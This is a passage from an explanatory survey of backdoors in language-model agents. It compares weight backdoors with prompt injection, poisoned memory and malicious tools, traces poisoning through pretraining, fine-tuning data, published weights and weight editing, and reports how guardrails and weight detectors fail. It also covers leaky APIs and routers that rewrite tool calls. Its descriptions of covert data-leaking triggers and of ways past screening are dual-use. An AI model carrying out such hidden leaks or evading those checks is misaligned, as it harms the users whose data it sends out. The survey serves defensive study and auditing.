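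The gap also varied. When Yang and colleagues widened the trigger to include goods such as shirts and boots, success fell to 68% for the request and 61% for the search results. When they mixed general conversations into the training data, it was 99% and 64%.

Later results suggest that the gap is not a general rule. Wang and colleagues tested triggers in web pages and shop listings on three models of similar age and got success rates of 91.4% to 100%. Their trigger in the request, tested on a different task, succeeded 85% to 100% of the time. However, they poisoned half the training data, a much larger share than Yang and colleagues did. Zeng and colleagues reached 98.6% to 100% on an 8-billion-parameter model made for terminal work, wherever the trigger was placed, but they measured the model's predictions on recorded runs and did not let the agent act freely.

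Zeng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal state whether a trigger was present. The classifiers were more accurate for triggers in observations, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues' explanation would suggest. The surrounding text may have helped, because a classifier given only what came before the trigger still did better than chance. For example, a trigger such as "credit card" tends to appear during work on payments.

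The backdoored agents completed about as many purchases as the clean one. With 50 poisoned examples, completion was 94% in the request experiment and 89% in the search-results experiment, compared with 86% for the clean model in both. The score for how well the purchase matched the request fell from about 65 to 48 in the first experiment and from about 64 to 40 in the second. A buyer's order for sneakers would have gone through, but the sneakers would often have matched the request less well.

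### Four ways to get the same hidden call

Suppose the tenant's log shows that her agent sent a copy of the landlord's letter to an unknown server. A backdoor in the model's weights is one explanation, but people often confuse it with three others:

- **Prompt injection.** The letter contains a line in white text that tells any AI assistant to send a copy to that server, and the model obeys.
- **Poisoned memory or documents.** The agent keeps notes between sessions, and one says that letters about rent disputes should also go to a "checking service". The agent finds the note when it reads the new letter.
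- **A malicious tool.** The agent makes a correct call to the translation tool, and the tool's own code forwards the letter.

If the backdoor is in the model's weights, a mention of a rent dispute is enough to trigger it, even if the letter, the notes and the tools contain nothing malicious.

| Cause | Did someone alter the model? | Does the content the agent reads carry an instruction? | Does replacing the model end the problem? |
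|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the weights | Yes | It need not; an ordinary word is enough | Yes, if the new model is clean |
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | No, although another model may resist better |
| Poisoned memory or documents | No | Often; it may instead be a false record that the agent imitates | No, the store needs cleaning |
| Malicious tool | No | Not necessarily; the tool's code can do the harm | No, the tool has to go |

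Matsuoka notes that a weight backdoor, an implant in memory and a prompt injection can all leave the same record of tool calls, so the tenant can't identify the cause from the call alone. The last column matters because she could download a new model, see the same call the next day, and wrongly conclude that the new model has a backdoor too.

In Matsuoka's analysis, the remedy depends on where the fault is. The owner of a backdoored model has to replace it with a known good version and withdraw any models derived from it. A poisoned memory has to be rebuilt from records whose origin is known. If an extension is malicious, the owner has to remove it and change every password and key it could reach. After a prompt injection that left nothing behind, clearing the agent's current context and quarantining the document that carried it is enough.

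The categories can overlap. A tool can deliver a prompt injection through hidden instructions in its description. An injected document can also cause an agent to save a note, which remains as poisoned memory after the session ends. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) describes an attack that combines a backdoor with prompt injection, in which the model is trained to obey an injected instruction whenever a trigger surrounds it. Installing a clean model would remove this trained obedience, but the clean model might still follow the injected instruction.

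### Narrow and broad uses of the word

Researchers disagree on which of these to call a backdoor. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, write that backdoor attacks on agents are "also referred to as indirect prompt injection attacks". Their "RAG backdoor" (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation) is a poisoned document in a store the agent retrieves information from. They found that 15 of 18 models were vulnerable to it, but the attacker needs no access to the training data or the weights, so this finding is about how clean models treat retrieved text.

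*BackdoorAgent* also uses "backdoor" broadly, for triggers that enter through an agent's planning, memory or tools. It covers seven attacks, six of which were tested on closed commercial models whose weights the researchers could not change. The seventh, BadAgent by Wang and colleagues, requires training the model and was not included in those tests. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) uses "prompt-induced backdoor" for malicious instructions and examples hidden in a system prompt.

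There is a good case for the broad usage. Matsuoka describes the behaviour of a whole agent system as

P(a | x, e, m, h) = P_mal(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 1

P(a | x, e, m, h) = P_benign(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 0

where a is the action, x the current input, e the environment, m the memory and h the harness. T is 1 when the trigger condition holds and 0 otherwise. A weight backdoor stores this rule in the model, but a note in m or a setting in h can produce the same rule with a clean model. AgentPoison, an attack on memory that Matsuoka cites, succeeded more than 80% of the time on average and reduced ordinary performance by less than 1%. From outside, that looks exactly like a backdoor. The tenant loses the same letter either way, and a harness that blocks calls to unknown servers would stop the agent from sending it in both cases.

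The argument for the narrow usage is that defenders have to inspect and replace different things in each case. Zeng and colleagues point out that someone who controls an agent's context can try to filter out injected instructions, whereas harmless content can trigger a backdoor in the weights. A filter would have no reason to block the words "rent dispute", for example. In a presentation, Vassilev of NIST lists backdoor poisoning under attacks on training, separately from attacks on a model in use. The broad usage also makes published success rates hard to compare, because one figure may measure how well a model learned a hidden rule and another how readily an unmodified model follows injected instructions.

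"Backdoor" here still means a rule in the model's weights, whether someone put it there by training or by editing the weights directly. This narrow usage makes it clearer how to trace a hidden call back to its cause. Prompt injection, poisoned memory and malicious tools keep their own names. Matsuoka also reserves "model-weight backdoor" for changes in the weights, but accepts "contextual backdoor" for a dormant rule in memory if the writer says where the rule is. That is a reasonable compromise, although using "backdoor" without a qualifier has already caused confusion.

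### A web page that ends up in the weights

Boisvert and colleagues tested a case that crosses these boundaries. A strong "teacher" agent browses the web or uses tools, and a smaller "student" is later trained on records of its runs. An attacker plants instructions in a page or tool result, the teacher follows them and sends out private data, and the record of that run goes into the student's training set.

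The attack on the teacher is prompt injection, because the teacher follows instructions on the page and its weights don't change. The student learns from the record, which changes its weights, so by the narrow definition it may have acquired a backdoor even though the attacker never touched the training data directly.

Boisvert and colleagues, however, used the injected instructions themselves as the student's trigger. To test whether this was simply prompt injection, they gave the same injected text to the student without the poisoned training. On τ-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the attack succeeded 17% of the time without that training and 100% with it. On WebArena, where agents navigate websites, the success rate rose from 41% to about 92%.

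Training clearly contributed to the increase, but part of the increase may not come from the backdoor. The student completed only 0.6% of the WebArena tasks before training and about 16% after, and a student that is better at using tools may also be better at carrying out an injected command. Comparing it with a student trained on clean records would separate the two effects.

The student's weights now make it more likely to take the harmful action when this text appears, so it has a backdoor whose trigger is also an instruction. Going back to the untrained student would make the attack succeed less often but wouldn't stop it, because that model sometimes obeyed the same text. Boisvert and colleagues formally describe the trigger and the injected instructions as separate, but in the experiment one piece of text served as both. The results therefore don't show whether a harmless word would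 work as a trigger.

*Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) studies agents that turn records of past work into a "skill", a written procedure that the agent loads for later tasks. An attacker who influences those records can plant a conditional rule in the skill. The rule lies dormant until triggered, much like one in a student model's weights, but the model itself is unaltered. By the narrow definition, this is poisoned memory rather than a backdoor, and any new model that loads the same skill will also load the rule.

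## How a backdoor gets into an agent's model

The attacker in Boisvert and colleagues' experiment changed a student model's weights by writing on a web page. Other people could change those weights more directly, because many people handle a model before anyone uses it as an agent.

Suppose the tenant's translation agent comes from a small software firm. The firm downloaded an open-weight model, trained it further on records of another agent handling letters, and now sells access to the result. Somebody planted the rule that sends letters about rent disputes to a second server, and the firm wants to know who could have done it.

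### From web text to a working agent

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection, most of it copied from the web. In post-training, developers use a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset to teach it to follow instructions and use tools. A firm that wants an agent for a particular job then picks a finished model, gathers records of an agent doing that job, and fine-tunes (further trains) the model on them. The firm can buy the records, download them, or produce them by running its own agent.

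| Stage | Who could corrupt it | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Authors of web text | A stranger who posts on a great many pages |
| Publishing the weights | The publisher | Someone who uploads an "improved" copy of a popular model |
| Buying or downloading records of runs | The supplier of the data | A company that sells records of agents translating letters |
| Recording runs with the firm's own agent | The owner of a site or tool the agent visits | A translation service that the agent calls |
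| Storing and loading the model | Anyone who can alter the saved file | An intruder with a stolen staff account |

Microsoft, which sells security software as well as AI, has warned its customers about two of these routes. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can trigger remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on somebody else's computer. For the tenant, that would be worse than losing one letter, because the attacker's program could read anything her account can open.

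### Poisoned data and poisoned models

Boisvert and colleagues tested attacks by a corrupt data supplier, a corrupt publisher of model weights and a corrupt owner of a site or tool. In the main experiments, the backdoor action was a hidden call that sent the user's personal details, or a description of what the user wanted, to a remote server. The agent then went back to its task.

The tests used 115 retail and 25 airline tasks from τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, and 165 web tasks from WebArena. The models had between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. An attack counted as successful only if the agent sent the data to the attacker's address.

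| Attacker | What the attacker corrupted | Success on τ-Bench | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of data | 2.5% of the τ-Bench examples, 1% of the WebArena examples | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| Publisher of weights | The model, before the developer fine-tuned it on clean data | Above 90% | 100% |
| Owner of a site or tool | Pages or tool results that the data-collecting agent read | 100% | 91.7% |

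The figure in the paper's abstract, leaks with "over 80% success", is therefore somewhat conservative. The paper's later claim that poisoning 2% of the data is enough matches the results on WebArena but not on τ-Bench. On τ-Bench, 80 poisoned examples (2% of the set) produced the hidden call in about 1% of tasks, while 100 examples produced it in 97%. Because the threshold is so sharp, a developer who trains a trial model on part of a supplier's data and finds nothing wrong has learned little about the full dataset.

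For the publisher's attack to work, the developer only has to download the model. Boisvert and colleagues heavily poisoned a model, then fine-tuned it on up to several thousand clean examples, as an unsuspecting firm might, and the backdoor remained.

Each of these attackers must know which tools the agent will have and how it calls them, because the harness rejects malformed calls. The agent must also have a tool that can send data to an arbitrary address. Boisvert and colleagues added this ability to their web agent, and they argue that deployed agents increasingly have it through connections to systems such as customer databases and logging services. An agent without such a tool could not leak data this way, though a backdoor might use its other tools to delete records or change permissions.

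How noticeable a backdoor is also depends on the action it triggers. When Boisvert and colleagues trained a web agent to go to an attacker's website instead of making a hidden call, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. Redirecting an agent takes it off the page it was working on, while an agent that makes one extra call can continue its task, which makes the call much harder to notice.

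### Why environment poisoning needs no access to the training set

The owner of a site or tool can poison a firm's training data without having to persuade the firm to accept a dataset, as a corrupt supplier must, because the firm's own agent collects the poisoned examples. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. As in their teacher-student experiment, the attacker writes only the text that the teacher model reads. The firm records the teacher's runs, checks them for quality and trains its smaller model on them.

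In the WebArena experiment, one model inferred a possible goal from each recorded run, and another scored how well the run fitted that goal. Poisoned runs got through this two-step quality check, and 1,242 of them ended up among about 54,000 training examples. On τ-Bench, where the compromised tool looked like a service for keeping compliance records, 200 of 4,000 examples were poisoned. The checks screened for incoherent or failed runs, so they missed runs that leaked data on the way to a correct result.

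How many poisoned examples an attacker gets depends on three things:

poisoned examples = runs that meet the injected text × share in which the teacher obeys × share that pass the check

An attacker in the real world can't fully control whether the teacher meets the injected text or obeys it. Boisvert and colleagues ran the websites and tools themselves, so they could decide how often the teacher met the text. On the open web, a firm's teacher might never visit the attacker's page. The owner of a popular tool is better placed, because they could inject text into every run that uses the tool. Newer teachers may also refuse more often than the WebArena teacher, which was a Llama model from 2024.

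The attacker's page or tool has a second use after training. If the finished agent visits it too, it can supply the trigger.

### Screening the data and the weights

A careful firm would screen recorded runs before training on them. Boisvert and colleagues tried this with four guardrail models, which are language models that label text as safe or harmful. Each cell below shows the share of poisoned examples that the guardrail flagged, followed by the share of clean examples it flagged.

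| Guardrail | Corrupt supplier, WebArena | Corrupt supplier, τ-Bench | Poisoned environment, WebArena | Poisoned environment, τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

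Only one of the sixteen cells shows a guardrail that works well enough to be worth using. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean τ-Bench examples because customer-service records contain many addresses and card numbers. Boisvert and colleagues say the guardrails fail because they judge inputs and outputs in isolation, even though the rest of the conversation can determine whether a call that sends out a customer's address is legitimate or a theft.

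The exception is AprielGuard, which caught 69.3% of the poisoned WebArena runs with no false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues still count this as a failure, because several hundred poisoned runs would remain, and in their other WebArena experiment 225 were enough for the backdoor to start working. They are right if a firm simply deletes the flagged runs and trains on the rest. But a person who opened a few of the roughly 860 flagged runs would have found the injected text and could have searched the other runs for it.

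They also left out a simpler check, which is to list every address the recorded runs send data to. The poisoned runs in these experiments contained a call to the attacker's server. A firm whose runs contact a dozen known services would notice an extra one immediately, but the check would be less useful for runs that visit thousands of websites.

Guardrails that monitored the trained agents as they ran did little better. After environment poisoning, the attack succeeded every time on τ-Bench, with or without guardrails. On WebArena, it succeeded 91.7% of the time without a guardrail, 84.6% with LlamaFirewall and 92.7% with Granite Guardian.

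The weight-based detector, Watch the Weights, subtracts a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards. It reduces the difference to a few main directions of change, then measures how strongly the model's internal activity lines up with those directions on each task. It flags any task where this measure falls outside the range seen on clean examples. Boisvert and colleagues tried it on the models that had started out with a backdoor. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of the clean τ-Bench tasks and 100% of the clean WebArena tasks, so it barely distinguished triggered tasks from clean ones.

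Boisvert and colleagues blame the clean examples they used to set the detector's normal range. For τ-Bench, these were mostly general tool use, so ordinary airline bookings looked abnormal. The detector might do much better with examples that match the agent's real work, but someone who has just downloaded a model may not have any.

### Poisoning the web text

Authors of web text are the furthest from the finished agent and have the least control over it. They don't know which model will learn from their text, or whether any will. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted on a web page ends up in a training collection:

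P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first factor comes from a sample of about 182,000 crawled pages. The 0.13% result is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training collection. Outsiders can also place adverts on other people's pages, but the extracted text never includes their content. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments rather than posting them on real sites, so the true figure may be lower if many sites block automated posts.

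*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes what poisoned text could do once it was in the pretraining data. The researchers, most of them connected with Anthropic, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the tokens. Later training, all on clean data, turned each model into an agent that answers requests with terminal commands. The backdoor action was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change the program at any time without changing the model again.

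The researchers tested two triggers. The ordinary one was any file path containing a certain company's name, and the rare one was a string of unusual characters.

| Model | Ordinary trigger, at least 1 success in 32 | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, at least 1 success in 32 | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
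| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The paper's main figures, 92.7% and 10.5%, count a request as a success if the model writes the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. The researchers justify this by saying that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times, and an attacker who wants to take over a computer needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for an attack on a whole company, but for a single request the relevant figures are 50.9% and 1.8%.

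The two measures together reveal something that neither does alone. If every request with the rare trigger had the same 1.8% chance on each attempt, the share with at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)^32 ≈ 44%

The backdoor acted at least once in 32 tries on 10.5% of the requests tested, so its successes must cluster on certain requests. For the other requests, repeating the same wording would not help the attacker much, although different wording might.

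On requests without a trigger, the poisoned models wrote the command in at most 0.06% of attempts after post-training, and models trained without the poison never wrote it. The results depend heavily on how the attacker writes the poisoned documents. The figures above are for the more effective of two kinds of document. With the other kind, the 4B model reached 3.2% for the ordinary trigger and 0.0% for the rare one.

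These agents were simpler than the ones in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments. They answered each request in one turn, and the researchers searched the answer for the harmful command without running it. The experiment shows that web text can plant an action in an agent, but it does not show a Thought-Attack, because the researchers did not check whether the agents still completed the user's task correctly when the trigger was present. The agents also performed poorly. The poisoned 4B models exactly matched the reference command in 11.5% of test requests, and the clean model did so in 11.9%.

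#### How much text it takes

When 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the collection, were poisoned, the 4B model responded to the rare trigger at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of requests. Counting each attempt separately, the rate was 0.07%, or roughly 22 successes in 32,000. The same requests without the trigger produced no successes, so the effect is probably real, but it comes from a single training run. A run with twenty times as many poisoned documents had a lower 32-attempt rate, 0.8%, which the researchers attribute to chance.

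In the agent experiments, the researchers also tried 250 poisoned documents, which had no effect in any of the five runs, covering all three model sizes. Souly and colleagues (2025) had found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in a language model regardless of its size or the size of its training collection, but their backdoors changed only what a chat model wrote.

The main result needed far more documents, 0.1% of the collection, which is about half a million judging by the smaller runs. Graf and colleagues estimate how many pages an attacker must try to post on by dividing the number of documents wanted by the chance of inclusion. For 250 documents, this is about 190,000 pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. For half a million, it is nearly 400 million pages. Even that is an underestimate, because the experiment inserted whole documents, while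 a comment shares its page with other text.

### Whether larger models are safer

A 4-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, and few companies would trust one with important work. These results would matter much less if larger models resisted poisoning.

Larger models don't seem to resist poisoning during fine-tuning. With 5% of the τ-Bench examples poisoned, Boisvert and colleagues measured attack success of 47.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 99.7% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The smallest model also performed worst on its assigned tasks.

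*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that attack success rose with model size for both triggers. Each figure averages three training runs, which varied a lot. With the ordinary trigger, all three 4B runs (87.9% to 96.7%) had higher success rates than any run of a smaller model (at most 83.5%). With the rare trigger, the runs ranged from 0.3% to 9.4% at 1.7B and from 3.8% to 20.0% at 4B, so the increase is much less certain. The paper predicts that frontier models will be at least as vulnerable, but this extrapolates from three small sizes to models that are orders of magnitude larger.

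There is also evidence for the opposite trend. Graf and colleagues poisoned the pretraining of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to make them favour one brand over another. Before fine-tuning, the poison shifted the preferences of both the smallest and largest models by about 19 percentage points. After fine-tuning on clean data, a shift of 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. Kerkoporta, the backdoor that Syros and colleagues planted in coding agents, worked less reliably in the larger of the two models when the repositories were unfamiliar.

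These results don't contradict each other outright. A slight general preference for Citroën over Renault differs from a command that a model writes only when it sees a trigger, and clean training may wear away the preference more easily than the command. But the results mean that "larger models are more vulnerable" is a finding only about particular backdoors.

Larger models also learn from larger collections, so it matters whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the collection. The agent experiments offer weak evidence that the share matters. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, a 1.7B model trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8%, while the 4B model trained on 100 billion tokens reached 0.8%. Each result comes from a single run, so chance could explain much of the gap. If the share matters, an attacker who wanted to poison 0.1%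 of a 10-trillion-token collection would need about 50 million documents.

A buyer therefore has little reason to think a larger model is safe from a corrupt supplier or publisher. For web text, the evidence is weaker both for and against larger models being safer, and any protection they have may come more from the amount of text they are trained on than from their size.

### Changing the weights after training

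An attacker can also add a backdoor to a clean model after training, while it is in storage. *Lazare, veni foras* describes a backdoor planted by altering fewer than ten neurons that the model rarely used, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. The attacker needs no training data and does not have to retrain the model, but must be able to change the saved weights. A stolen account or a compromised storage system could provide that access, so building a model in-house does not prevent the attack. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

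Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier agents can identify the anomalous weights such edits leave. Pogorelec says that reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison. The implanted neurons show up as large changes in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly. A backdoor introduced through poisoned examples would probably be harder to spot this way, because its changes are mixed in with those of the fine-tuning.

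### What each attacker needs and what a buyer can check

| Attacker | What the attacker needs | What stands in the way | What a buyer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of web text | The ability to publish a lot of text | Filters, and not knowing what the developer will collect | Whether the developer discloses its sources |
| Supplier of data | A developer who accepts the data, and knowledge of the agent's tools | Screening before training | The addresses that recorded runs contact, and who made the recordings |
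| Publisher of weights | People who download the model | The publisher's reputation | The weights, against those of the model it claims to build on |
| Owner of a site or tool | A visit from the teacher agent, which must then obey | A teacher that refuses, and checks on recorded runs | Where the developer recorded its runs |
| Intruder in storage | Permission to alter the saved file | Access controls | The file, against the developer's original |

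Comparing files is the easiest of these checks. A developer can publish a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the weights, and a buyer can compute it again after downloading to see whether it matches. A digital signature also confirms who released the file. Neither helps if the publisher planted the backdoor, because the poisoned file will pass both checks. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also notes that documents such as model cards and lists of components make a model's history more transparent but do not establish that it behaves safely.

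Comparing weights has a similar weakness. Subtracting the original model from a fine-tuned one isolates what the fine-tuning added, so a backdoor that was already in the original doesn't show up in the difference. The buyer would then need an earlier version, but none exists if the backdoor came from web text, because the model learned it along with everything else. In that case, the only remaining evidence is in the training data, which developers seldom publish. Graf and colleagues point out that if the data is published, attackers can study it and its filters too.

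The firm that made the tenant's agent can compare its copy of the model with the publisher's, ask its data supplier how it made the recordings, and search its own recorded runs for calls to the second server. If the firm finds the server's address in those runs, it knows how the backdoor got in. Otherwise, the downloaded model becomes the most likely source. The tenant has bought access to the agent but has neither the weights nor the runs, so she can only ask the firm which model it started from and whether it made these checks.

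## What makes an external API insecure for an agent

An external API is insecure for an agent if the agent's owner has no good reason to trust it with the data the agent sends or to trust the results it returns. This is broader than the usual meaning in computer security, where an insecure service has a software flaw that an attacker can exploit. Such a flaw is one reason not to trust a service, but an owner can have others. The second server in the tenant's case would be the wrong place for her letter even if its software had no flaws. These other reasons depend on the data, so an owner might reasonably send a weather service the name of a city but not a medical record.

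### Four reasons not to trust a service

An API's operator may be hostile. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos planted unique links and credentials in about two million prompts and watched for anyone who used them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that some sellers on a marketplace for AI models offered the lowest prices and logged what their customers sent. One of these sellers took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand.

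A hostile source can also provide the service it advertises. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a model that runs on the user's own computer to find and remove personal information. *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a look-alike on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The look-alike copied the original's description and function but also loaded a program that stole information. Its victims downloaded software rather than calling an API, but an agent that picks a remote service by its description runs the same risk.

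An honest service may be poorly protected. Dragos found that intruders had been copying data from three companies that run AI models for others, in one case since mid-July, and none of the three knew until the researchers told them. At one company, the intruder got every planted request the researchers sent during a few short periods in late October, including some the company had rejected before a model ran. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers who exploited exposed installations of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different model providers, and stole credentials.

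An agent may have no authority to send data to a service, even if the service is honest and well protected. Suppose a hospital clerk's agent sends a patient's letter to a reputable translation company with which the hospital has no agreement. The clerk had no right to pass the letter on, even though the translation is good and nobody steals the letter.

The fourth problem is an untrustworthy intermediary between the agent and an otherwise acceptable service. One of the keys Dragos planted passed through a company that forwards requests to model providers. That company was quietly sending some of its traffic to the marketplace, where a seller read the key. A customer could have checked both the company and the model provider without learning about the seller.

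The owner's response should depend on why the API is insecure. Better security could make a poorly protected service acceptable, and a contract might do the same for an unauthorised one. Neither helps against a hostile operator. If only the intermediary is at fault, the owner may be able to keep using the service by connecting to it directly.

### What goes out and what comes back

Every call sends data, even a simple lookup. If an agent searches for a tenant's landlord by name together with the word "eviction", the search company can infer that the tenant may be in trouble. She can't take the data back, and she won't know who has a copy. In the Dragos study, someone posted a secret link in a workplace chat 24 days after the researchers had sent it in a prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it.

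An API's result can also mislead the agent. *Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how an attacker who controls an API's output could insert, replace or delete key information, and the model then uses the altered output in its answer. If a malicious translation API changes the tenant's deadline from 3 May to 13 May, the agent may enter the wrong date in her calendar and draft a reply that arrives too late. She doesn't read German, so she is unlikely to notice.

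An agent's owner may have good reason to trust a service to protect data but not to return reliable answers, or the reverse. A translator might translate letters perfectly but sell them. An agent reveals little by reading a public forum, but it shouldn't take medical advice from one.

Some calls also change something outside the agent, such as a bank balance, a record or a permission. A €900 payment to the landlord moves money even if the instruction reveals nothing new to the bank and the bank's confirmation is accurate. Disclosure can also lead to such changes. The thief who took the keys that Dragos had planted tried to add new users to the accounts those keys opened, to keep access.

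An agent's final answer may not reveal harmful actions it took along the way. Xu and colleagues gave agents ordinary jobs, such as redacting a document, and a choice of three programs that produced identical output. One of the three also did something forbidden, such as sending data out or reading an unrelated file. A judge who sees only the request and the output cannot tell whether the run was harmful. When harmful and harmless runs are equally common, such a judge can be right no more than half the time on average.

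These agents made bad choices without a backdoor. In the experiment that varied the order of the list, they ran the harmful program in 27 of 60 trials when it came first and never when it came second or third. Seven models that had always avoided it when they had a choice ran it in 55 of 175 trials (31%) when it was the only program available. A call to an insecure service is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor if the service was first on the list or the only one available.

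### Back-Reveal: a leak that looked like a search

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, published in April 2026, describes a backdoor called Back-Reveal that uses both directions. In the scenario, an attacker publishes a fine-tuned open-weight model as a specialist assistant, and people download it and connect it to their tools. One tool reads what the agent has stored about its user, such as name, location, contact details and earlier conversations, and another looks up information from external sources. When the trigger appears, the agent reads the stored information and sends it to the attacker's server in a request that looks like ordinary retrieval. It then answers the user's question.

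Each tool has a legitimate purpose, and an agent with only one of them could not leak the stored information this way. An owner who approves tools one at a time could easily approve both.

The researchers tested three models as assistants for livestreamers, people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. Each trigger consisted of one to five ordinary words from the relevant field. The table shows how often the backdoor activated; the lower figure is for one-word triggers and the higher is for five-word triggers.

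| Model | Livestreaming | Medical | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% to 97.9% | 94.5% to 98.1% | 94.7% to 98.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 95.2% to 98.3% | 95.3% to 98.5% | 95.5% to 98.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.2% to 98.7% | 96.4% to 98.8% | 96.6% to 98.8% |

The field made almost no difference. An activation counted only if the model requested the stored information and then sent a request to the attacker's address. The tools ran in a sandbox with invented user data.

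Two gaps in the measurements make it harder to judge how well the backdoor would stay hidden. The low false-trigger rates were measured on general-purpose questions, which rarely resemble the triggers. A carer's everyday questions about medicines and memory are much closer to the triggers, so the rate among the attacker's targets could be higher. The researchers also did not report grading the model's answers in triggered runs, though they trained it to give a helpful answer after the leak. Those answers are probably still helpful, since nothing about the extra calls prevents the model from answering well.

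The attacker's server can also send back text that steers the conversation, so that the user reveals more on later turns. The paper estimates how many of ten personal details would leak over T turns, at two new details per successful turn:

expected details leaked ≈ min(2 × (p + p² + … + p^T), 10)

Here p is the chance that a turn succeeds. The paper estimates the result after five turns at about 7.8 details if the user always cooperates, and about 0.8 if there is only a 25% chance at each turn that the user stays engaged and the trigger persists. The researchers calculated these figures without observing any real conversations, and they call the first an upper bound. The 7.8 figure also looks too high for their formula, because their measured rates imply a p between about 0.79 and 0.86, which gives 5.2 to 6.5 details. It is closer to the result if a failed turn does not stop later ones from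 succeeding.

### Routers between the agent and the model

The translation service receives only what the agent sends it at step 2, while a router, which forwards an agent's requests to one or more model providers, receives the text of every step. People use routers because they are cheaper, because one account covers many models, or because a provider doesn't serve their country.

The router can read this text despite encryption. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider. Between the two connections, the router holds everything in readable form, including the tool calls the model returns, and can change them.

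Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, examined 28 routers that they had paid for and 400 free ones. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, breaks the results down:

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote a tool call to run an attacker's command or install an attacker's package | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
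| Led to use of a planted key for Amazon's cloud | 0 | 17 |
| Took money from a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

Nine of 428 routers is about 2%. One case among the 28 paid routers is weak evidence about paid routers in general. Even if the 28 were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 18%. The sample was not random, though. Crosley notes that most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and that the study left out gateways run by large companies.

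An honest router can end up in the same position if it is poorly protected. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected decoys, and other people's traffic soon began passing through them. The traffic included 440 Codex sessions and 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking for approval.

A newer study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found less cause for concern. It tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and accepted ordinary card or PayPal payments, and it confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 responses to harmless coding requests. However, four routers returned a total of 30 tool calls although the requests had forbidden them. One router returned 24 of these, and all 30 named a dummy tool that did nothing. None appeared when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later.

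The two studies are compatible. If 2.1% of all routers altered tool calls, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about 65% of the time:

(1 − 0.021)^20 ≈ 0.65

Wu and colleagues also used short, separate requests that contained no secrets, and they executed no tools, so a router that waits for a valuable target was unlikely to act. They point out that a router can store every conversation while returning correct answers, and their tests could not detect this.

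### What an altered call does to a coding agent

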